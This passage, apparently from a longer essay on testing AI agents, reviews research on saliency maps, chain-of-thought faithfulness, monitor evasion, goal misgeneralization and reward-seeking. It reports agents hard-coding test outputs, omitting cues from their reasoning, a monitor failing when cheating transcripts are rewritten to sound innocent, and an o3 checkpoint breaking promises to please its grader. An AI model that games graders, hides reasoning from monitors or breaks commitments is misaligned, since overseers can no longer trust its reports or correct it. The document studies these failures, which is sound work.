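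Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *Toybox*, had already tested the same story by observing behaviour, without maps. They gave two Breakout agents walls in which a tunnel was complete except for one brick, and repeated this for every brick. An agent that exploits tunnels should finish one quickly wherever it is. Instead, each agent sent the ball to much the same places whatever the wall looked like, one towards the right and the other towards the centre. The better agent averaged 777 points out of a possible 864, so it played very well without any general skill at tunnelling. Both agents did cope with launch angles that they may never have met in training, which supported another flattering hypothesis. Neither team tested the agent that inspired the tunnel story, and that agent may have learned something else.

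The other two case studies of Atrey and colleagues concern Amidar, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps were often as bright over the displayed score as over the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to find its way. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, so the score did matter to it. But the brightness over the score hardly changed and was at best weakly related to how much the agent's play suffered. The maps highlighted something relevant, but they didn't show what the agent used it for or how much depended on it.

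In the last case, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on saliency. A simple correlation would have been enough to show that the researchers were mistaken.

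Work on image classifiers gives further grounds for doubt. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier findings that some saliency maps are insensitive to a model's parameters, and that several methods rank pixels little better than chance, although later work showed that tests of such rankings can also mislead. Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody has a correct explanation of a trained network to compare them with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that an explanation can therefore be plausible, confident and wrong "with no way to tell". That seems too strong, because editing the game did show that the tunnel explanation was wrong, but it is much harder to show that an explanation is right. Maier, Bayer and Krauss have rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can try out explanation methods on a complex system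 whose workings are fully known.

### Can people identify an agent's goal from an explanation?

An explanation could also be accurate and still lead its readers to the wrong conclusion. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested what people can work out from the four kinds of explanation in the first table. ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning.)

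They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time. Each agent had a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill or ghost.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for each step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus 0.5 points for each step alive, so a quick death scores best.

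The researchers recruited 100 people through a crowdsourcing site and checked that they understood the task. Each participant answered four questions for each kind of explanation. Each question showed a position in the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant chose which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, after each set of four, their overall confidence and understanding.

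| Explanation | Correct answers | Overall confidence (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar past episode | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

Only the videos did clearly better than chance for every goal. Predicted rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. The sentences did well only for the surviving agent, at 46.5%. But participants who saw sentences chose "survive" more than any other answer, whichever agent they were judging. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about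 23%.

With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants most often thought that the agent trying to die was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if people and the network agree on which features matter for a given goal, and that otherwise people will keep misreading it in the same way.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Confident answers were generally more accurate than unconfident ones for the videos, but the 48 most confident answers for the sentences were right only 20.8% of the time, worse than guessing. Participants also felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, although they answered correctly about half as often with the sentences.

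The participants were members of the public looking at one game, and engineers who know their agent might do better. Each participant answered only four questions per method, some found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the agents did not always pursue their goals well. The task was also hard, because participants had to infer a long-term goal from saliency maps or sentences that concern only the next action. Still, researchers do draw such conclusions from saliency maps, as the 40 explanations in the earlier survey show.

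The success of the videos is less encouraging for explanation methods than it looks, because a video of a past episode is a record of behaviour. It gives the viewer more of the same kind of evidence as a black-box test, with the same weakness. If two agents with different aims behaved alike in training, their videos would look alike too.

Many studies measure only whether people feel informed by an explanation, which can differ from whether they are right. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers routinely rely on self-reported confidence or understanding, and call for measures of what people can do with an explanation. *CausalXRL* (2026) still assessed explainability by whether participants agreed that the explanations helped them understand the agents, were satisfying and contained enough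 information. It concluded from average ratings of 4.38 to 4.63 that the explanations were "highly effective". In the Ms. Pacman study, ratings of this sort barely differed between the best explanation and one that performed close to chance.

### Using an explanation to choose the next test

Saliency maps have exposed real faults in some cases. Greydanus and colleagues trained two groups of agents to copy an expert player. One group saw a few added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. The other saw random values in those pixels and had to learn from the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference.

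The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Without maps, 35.5% of the students said the agent that had learned from the game had the more robust strategy, and with maps 58.1% did. This is evidence that a map can reveal a fault that an agent's behaviour doesn't show. But the case was favourable, because the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew where to look.

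Maps also helped the same team find a fault it had not planted. Its Ms. Pacman agents played badly, and the maps suggested that the agents were not tracking the ghosts. The researchers then checked the reward function, which they could read directly, and found that it gave no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

Atrey and colleagues recommend this use, and conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. They propose that researchers state each claim in the form "X is salient, so the agent has learned representation Y, which results in behaviour Z". Researchers can use a claim in this form to predict what should happen when they edit the scene.

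Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) developed a more systematic procedure in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, over a set of 50 inputs, and track these totals through training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights rather than, for example, an object's size or colour. They repeat their main results with other saliency methods and compare them with behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. With this procedure, they found agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses, a weakness that scores alone did not reveal. They accept that the totals alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature, so the procedure includes tests of behaviour.

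Suppose a saliency map for the driving agent that stops at red lights is bright over the traffic light. The tester can conclude that blurring the light in that frame changes the network's output, but not that the agent stops because the light is red. A dark area is no easier to interpret. If the agent brakes whenever it sees either a red light or stationary cars ahead, blurring the light may change nothing when the cars are also in view.

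In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim would be that the light is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise red lights and will stop at one even when the junction is empty. The tester can check this by setting up an empty junction in the simulator. If the agent drives through, the claim is false. If it stops, the stop is the evidence that it responds to the light, and the map helped the tester choose which drive to try.

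## What the written reasoning of language-model agents reveals

A driving agent outputs a steering command and gives no reason for it. A language-model agent usually works through its task in a written chain of thought, often pages of ordinary prose, before it answers or calls a tool. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and writes that it cannot find the bug, so it will hard-code the outputs that the tests expect. A tester who reads this learns the agent's reason without training probes or drawing heat maps.

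A chain of thought has an advantage over a post-hoc explanation because it comes before the action and can shape it. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model may depend on its text during a long calculation, as a person does on scratch paper.

An agent's written reasoning is itself an output of its policy. Training that rewards only the outcome strengthens whatever text preceded a good outcome, whether or not that text describes what produced it. People who read a chain of thought as an explanation assume that the reasoning led to the answer, and that its important steps are explicit enough for someone else to reach the same answer from them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes both assumptions and reports experiments in which rewarding correct outcomes was not enough to make either true.

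### What "faithful" means

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split this into three conditions, with $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer:

- The reasoning is sufficient if the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low, so that someone who saw only the reasoning could predict the answer.
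- It is complete if $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that the prompt gives no further information about the answer to someone who already has the reasoning.
- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose a researcher adds a professor's wrong guess to a prompt, and the model switches to that answer while its reasoning stays almost the same. The reasoning is incomplete because it omits the guess's influence on the answer. Necessity, meaning that the model needed the written reasoning to reach its answer, is the hardest condition to judge from a transcript. A model might settle on an answer at once and then write a sensible derivation of it, and only an experiment that alters the derivation could show this.

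### Planting a cue

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to plant something in the prompt that will sway the model, then check whether the model admits it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, all trained at least partly by reinforcement learning, and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
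3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the option in the cue.
4. Have a judge, here the language model Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning and decide whether the model acknowledges relying on the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the model acknowledges the cue:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced and acknowledged}}{\text{influenced}} = \frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276} \approx 69.7\%$$

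The rate ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful, and model size did little to predict it. It also depended on the cue and the judge. Young scored every case a second time with a keyword search, then had a panel of three language models judge the cases where the search found nothing.

| Cue | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
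|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor cue. The keyword search counts any mention of the cue, even a passing one before the model presents the answer as its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter test by judging whether the answer depended on the cue. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by keyword search but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. Comparisons between studies are just as unreliable. Young reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025, using less explicit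 cues and a different judge.

What a tester can learn also depends on which text they can see. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young reads this as suppression. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. In either case, a tester who receives only the answers misses most of the evidence.

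Some researchers object to judging reasoning by whether it names the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without doing so, because the cue's influence may be visible in the steps. In one of its examples, the model reached the planted answer by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, a shift that a careful reader could notice. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a cue works as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, none of them wrong enough to stand out. The objection is a good reason not to call such models dishonest, but it is less reassuring to a tester, who usually has not planted the cue and does not know which step to look for.

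### What further training does

Jia and colleagues followed small open models through reinforcement learning. In their first experiment, a model with one billion weights was trained on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The reward depended only on the final number, so the model could score about 75% by copying the guess, and its accuracy did level off near there. The model followed wrong guesses more often as training went on, while the share of its reasoning that mentioned the guess stayed low and unstable.

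In the second experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion weights repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing visible tests. The 4-billion-weight model soon passed nearly all of them, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Many of its repairs were lookup tables of the expected outputs. The model almost never mentioned the tables in its reasoning, where it appeared to be analysing the bug.

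The third experiment is the most worrying for testers, because the training contained no cues and no obvious opportunity to cheat. Researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on ordinary mathematics problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 unseen problems. The longer the model had trained, the less often it mentioned the hints it followed. The researchers also tried a modified training procedure in which only the reasoning tokens directly adjust the weights. The resulting model followed wrong hints about as often, but by the looser of two measures it mentioned them in about 90% of cases. It scored no worse on problems without hints.

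These models are small, and results from elsewhere are mixed. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found modest gains in faithfulness from outcome-based training, which then levelled off. When that training taught models to exploit a cue, however, the models mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned the cheating inconsistently and mostly in passing. By contrast, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model on long additions. Reasoning written after reinforcement learning led to more correct answers than reasoning from earlier stages, even when Dalton gave it to the other checkpoints to finish.

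The findings may be compatible. Long addition is easier with the carried digits written down, so rewarding correct sums also rewards writing out those digits. A model can copy a professor's guess without any working, and it loses no reward by leaving the guess out of its written reasoning.

Training can also change the language of a model's reasoning. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has read large amounts of frontier models' reasoning. According to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), Schoen found that words such as "vantage" and "illusions" became more common during training, and estimated that their meaning was unclear about two-thirds of the time. Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training requires the reasoning to be in standard English.

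Rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, and OpenAI warns that stopping "bad thoughts" may not stop bad behaviour. Leaving the reasoning unscored may not keep it informative either. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that rewarding only actions can favour motivated reasoning.

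### When the reasoning is the only clue

Nobody can read the reasoning from thousands of test runs, so developers have other language models, called monitors, read it. Brodsky (2026) reported in the Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that such monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main sign of trouble. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured how badly monitoring fails in these cases.

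The researchers examined 1,095 recorded cases in which an agent had cheated on a command-line coding task, passing the automatic check without doing the work. A monitor that saw only the commands and their results detected the cheating in about 77% of the cases. It missed the other 251, where the agent's reasoning revealed the cheating. The researchers then had another model rewrite the reasoning to sound well-meant, without changing any commands or results.

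| Cases | Caught with the original reasoning | Caught with the innocent-sounding reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 150 cheats | 98% | 73% |
| 209 cheats that only the reasoning exposed | 96% | 4% |

The overall figure understates the collapse because it includes the easy cases. A fall of 92 points in 23% of the cases lowers the average by only about 21 points, close to the observed 25. An ordinary paraphrase made little difference, so the monitor was not merely reacting to edited text. An independent judge found the new text's statements about commands and results as accurate as the original ones, and only the intention behind them was false. Asking the monitor to be more sceptical barely helped, but giving it information from outside the transcript did help.

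This was an artificial attack on finished transcripts, and live agents were much worse at hiding their cheating. When the researchers told agents to cheat on 27 tasks and describe their work innocently, a monitor calibrated on each model's honest work caught all 127 cheats. It still caught 124 after the researchers rewrote the reasoning. The experiment shows that a high average catch rate gives little assurance about the cases where a tester most needs the reasoning.

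### The case for keeping reasoning legible

Despite these faults, written reasoning has exposed a great deal of misbehaviour. OpenAI found its monitor far more effective when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, because agents often wrote things like "Let's hack". A bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code might be very hard to find from the code alone. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article from the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) observes that AI agents that hacked other companies in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs, which made the incidents much easier to notice. Rein thinks current systems are still rather bad at concealment.

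There is also an argument that written reasoning should be good evidence on hard tasks, because an agent that cannot do something harmful without working it out in writing will leave that working in the text. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cites METR's argument that even "unfaithful" reasoning is partly informative in such cases. Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues make the general case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They call the opportunity to read a model's reasoning fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

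The argument weakens as models do more without writing anything down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news account of the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

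Models' control over their written reasoning is changing too. In March 2026 OpenAI found it reassuring that models were poor at shaping their reasoning on request. By November, a team at the company had reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. The team expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

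The decline may be partly reversible. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, this stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability.

### What a tester may infer

When the reasoning shows a problem, the tester has a strong lead but should check it against what the agent did, because a model may consider a shortcut and reject it, and monitors raise false alarms. The main monitor in Shiromani and Richter's study flagged 8.4% of honest runs. If an agent cheated in one run in ten, a monitor with that false-alarm rate that caught every cheat would flag about 18 of every 100 runs, 8 of them honest.

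A tester can also use an agent's stated reason to design an experiment. If the agent writes that it chose C because a professor did, the tester can remove the mention of the professor and run the case again. The same method works when the agent writes about what the grader will reward, or about being in a test. If the behaviour changes, the tester has evidence about its cause that does not depend on the agent's own account.

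Clean reasoning is worth much less, and how much less depends on how often the agent would have admitted a problem. If it cheats in a fraction $c$ of runs and reveals this in a fraction $m$ of those, and honest runs never look suspicious, then

$$P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{clean reasoning}) = \frac{c\,(1-m)}{1-cm}$$

If $c$ is 10% and $m$ is 70%, near Young's average, clean reasoning lowers the chance of a cheat from 10% to about 3%. If $m$ is 2%, as in the cases where training had taught models to exploit a cue, the chance falls only to 9.8%, so the tester learns almost nothing from reading the transcript.

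Testers seldom know $m$ for the behaviour that concerns them, and a convenient way of estimating it is biased. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared models told to behave in a certain way with models subject to the same influence only implicitly. Models tend to mention an explicit instruction in their reasoning. Without one, the monitor's detection rate fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of four settings and by 11 in a third. A tester who tells a model to misbehave and counts how often the monitor detects it will probably overestimate how much the reasoning reveals when a model has learned the same behaviour in training.

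A check that does not depend on the agent's text avoids this difficulty. In the program-repair experiment, the hidden tests exposed the failed repairs even though the reasoning looked like honest debugging.

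## Why agents with different aims can pass the same tests

Hidden tests can expose a program repair that only copies the expected answers, because a real repair gives different outputs on new inputs. But two different aims can produce the same behavior in every test the developers run. For example, an agent that stops for red lights and one that stops for the cars ahead will behave the same if every simulated red light has cars waiting at it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind cannot show which aim the agent has, because the data would look the same either way.

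### What a pass is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in the light of evidence, shows how much a test result should count. For two possible aims $A$ and $B$ and a result $D$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the result is under each aim. Let $A$ be stopping for red lights and $B$ stopping for the cars ahead, and start from even odds. At a busy junction, an agent with either aim would stop with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a thousand stops would leave the odds unchanged. Suppose the tester then clears the junction of other cars. If an agent with aim $A$ would stop there with probability 0.9 and an agent with aim $B$ with probability 0.1, a single stop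 moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of $A$.

The thousand passes are still evidence of competence. An agent that fails 1% of the time at busy junctions would pass them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, so the tester can practically rule out an agent that unreliable.

Running many tests can also help if the aims predict slightly different pass rates. If the probability of passing each test is 0.99 under $A$ and 0.98 under $B$, a thousand independent passes favour $A$ by more than 25,000 to 1. But the tester would have to know both probabilities to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody knows a neural network's behaviour that precisely.

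When two aims would produce the same test results, those results do not change the odds of one aim against the other. Even odds may overstate the chance that the agent has the intended aim. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn proxy goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because a proxy depends on a simpler feature or provides more frequent signs of progress.

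### The agent that ran to the right

The same team produced the best-known example of a proxy goal. CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places they could reach. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

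The benchmark's designers varied the training levels a great deal so that agents would learn to cope with new situations. But this variety could not separate the two aims, because the coin's position never changed. Testing the agents on ten thousand new levels from the same generator would not have separated them either.

When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agents learned to find coins anywhere. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained a maze-running agent to reach a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

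Even a test that separates the aims is easy to misread. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie in the way. The agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come only from avoiding monsters and lava, so its score doesn't show that it was trying to collect coins, even poorly.

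A collected coin is weak evidence that an agent seeks coins. If a coin-seeking agent would collect 95% of the coins and an agent that runs right would collect 55.5%, each coin collected favours coin-seeking by about 1.7 to 1 (0.95/0.555), while each coin missed favours running right by about 9 to 1 (0.445/0.05).

"Running right" is only one description of what the agent learned. An agent that heads for a tall, left-facing wall would also have reached the coin in every training level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could favour "running right" over "heading for the wall". They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies, so the network as a whole may not have a single aim.

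Sometimes the training reward does not even specify what the designers wanted. The same researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, so training did not favour shape over colour. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### When the rival aim is the grader's approval

If an agent is trained to collect a coin, a tester can move the coin to check whether the agent pursues it or a proxy. Language-model agents may learn to satisfy whatever process scores them, a proxy that is harder to separate from the intended aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards.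 The grader may be scoring the model in training, testing it or monitoring it in use.

In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 4.

An agent can earn high reward without meeting this definition. One boat-racing agent circled and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no representation of a grader. A language model can hack its reward out of habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may never cheat if it expects the grader to reward honest work.

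The remedy that worked in CoinRun, moving the coin during training so that always running right lost reward, may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader wants earns full reward on every new training case, so training has nothing to penalise. Its behaviour will probably differ from the intended behaviour where the grader is mistaken, absent or no longer able to affect it. The absence of a grader is hard to test, because every test has a grader of some sort.

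### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The study's solution is to change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The simplest way would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. When the team added one such line to GPT-5.5's prompt, two gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour became slightly negative.

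The team therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that present a false claim as fact. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each preference of each party, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what a party rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, so that the trained model has no behaviour to copy.

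Most of the experiments concern coding style, where either choice gives a working program. The choices are whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop.

Changing one belief at a time did not work. The team took a model that it had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. In the same way, a model that serves its users might infer their tastes from the grader's. The final method rules out this inference by setting two parties against each other:

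1. Take two copies of the same checkpoint.
2. Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Train the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each writes comprehensions.
5. Subtract the rate of the copy whose grader prefers loops from the rate of the copy whose grader prefers comprehensions.

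With $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the opposing party, $f$ for comprehensions, $\neg f$ for loops and $R$ for the rate of comprehensions, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the two rates are 90% and 10%, the gap is 80 points and the model follows the grader. A model that followed users just as strongly would score −80, and one that kept to its own habits would score about zero. Models that look alike in ordinary coding tests should therefore get three different results. To compare tasks, the team converts the rates to log-odds, because the rate for a style that a model already uses 98% of the time can rise by only two points.

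The opposing party can be users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU regulation on coding style that should carry little weight.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from one o3 capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any preference in their training documents.

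Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these demands. In the test, the agent needs a file-editing tool to complete a programming task, but can get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The team ran each version about 300 times and counted how often the agent made the promise and then broke it.

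| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint neither broke its promise more often in the right-hand condition, as a model that followed the leadership would have, nor kept its promise in both conditions, as a model that valued promises for their own sake would have. Its behavior depended on the grader in a similar way in a second test, in which the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

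The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest, though the opposite belief made it far more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty makes honesty more salient to the model, whichever party the text says favours it. Both copies read such text, so the gap between their rates is a better guide to the effect of the beliefs than either rate alone.

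The right-hand condition also shows how an ordinary honesty test could mislead. If a developer had tested both checkpoints only when the model expected honesty to earn reward, the early one would have avoided breaking its promise in 76% of runs and the late one in 91%. The developer would naturally have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

Reading the agents' reasoning would have revealed only part of the problem. On separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, but wrote reasoning about the grader in only 30–32%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without the reasoning. A language model labeled the transcripts, and the researchers describe it as noisy.

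### How far to trust the measurement

Nobody knows the true aim of an o3 checkpoint, so the team first tried the method on models whose aims it had set. It trained three versions of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified whom each version was trained to please. For instance, the grader-pleasing version showed an 81-point gap between the grader and users when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

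On the other three evaluations, however, the user-pleasing version came out slightly on the grader's side. The team attributes this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and training moved it towards users on all four evaluations. That is plausible, but it means a small gap cannot show which party a model really favours. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable evidence.

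A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected GPT-OSS-120B more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the training had taught the models something broader than editing test files.

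It is harder to tell whether the models believed the documents. In one invented transcript, OpenAI's chief executive treats double quotation marks as an expression of the company's core values. A grader that checks coding style is more believable than that, perhaps especially to a model with long experience of graders. This difference alone could widen the gap without any change of aim. The team asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with no clear advantage for the grader's documents. The team counts this as weak evidence against the explanation. A search of about 80,000 outputs found only one in which a model considered whether the implanted information was a red herring, although a model can doubt something without writing it down.

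I find a different objection more serious: the late checkpoint may side with the grader because the grader is the party it remembers.

In their written reasoning, the checkpoints almost never mentioned the other parties' preferences, and the late checkpoint mentioned the grader's more often than the early one did. The agent may therefore have forgotten what the leadership wanted rather than defied it. However, all the checkpoints recalled both sides' preferences at high rates when the team asked directly. The gap also still grew when the team kept only outputs whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, but on ten of the 14 evaluations this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs. In one transcript from the promise test, which the team chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, works out that the grader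 would fail an honest answer, and breaks the promise.

The results also vary between tasks. For the four main evaluations, the team calculated the probability that the gap in the grader's favour was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

| Evaluation | Against users | Against OpenAI's leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Promise test (coding style only) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
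| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

The gap against users probably shrank on the ethical dilemmas. On the ten other evaluations, 20 of the 30 probabilities were above 0.95. The researchers do not know why the tasks differ, and they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming problems.

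A small gap in a new model would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The second explanation is plausible because the team had to adjust its documents and training procedure extensively before the method worked. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a member of the team wrote that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, and that developers could probably train even current models to notice false facts.

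### What safety training may change

Because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, the 87% figure does not apply to any model that OpenAI released. A reader in the same discussion expected safety training to increase the influence of the developer's preferences. The reader also had doubts, because the released version of GPT-OSS-120B leans towards the grader despite its safety training, and because safety training by reinforcement learning also uses graders.

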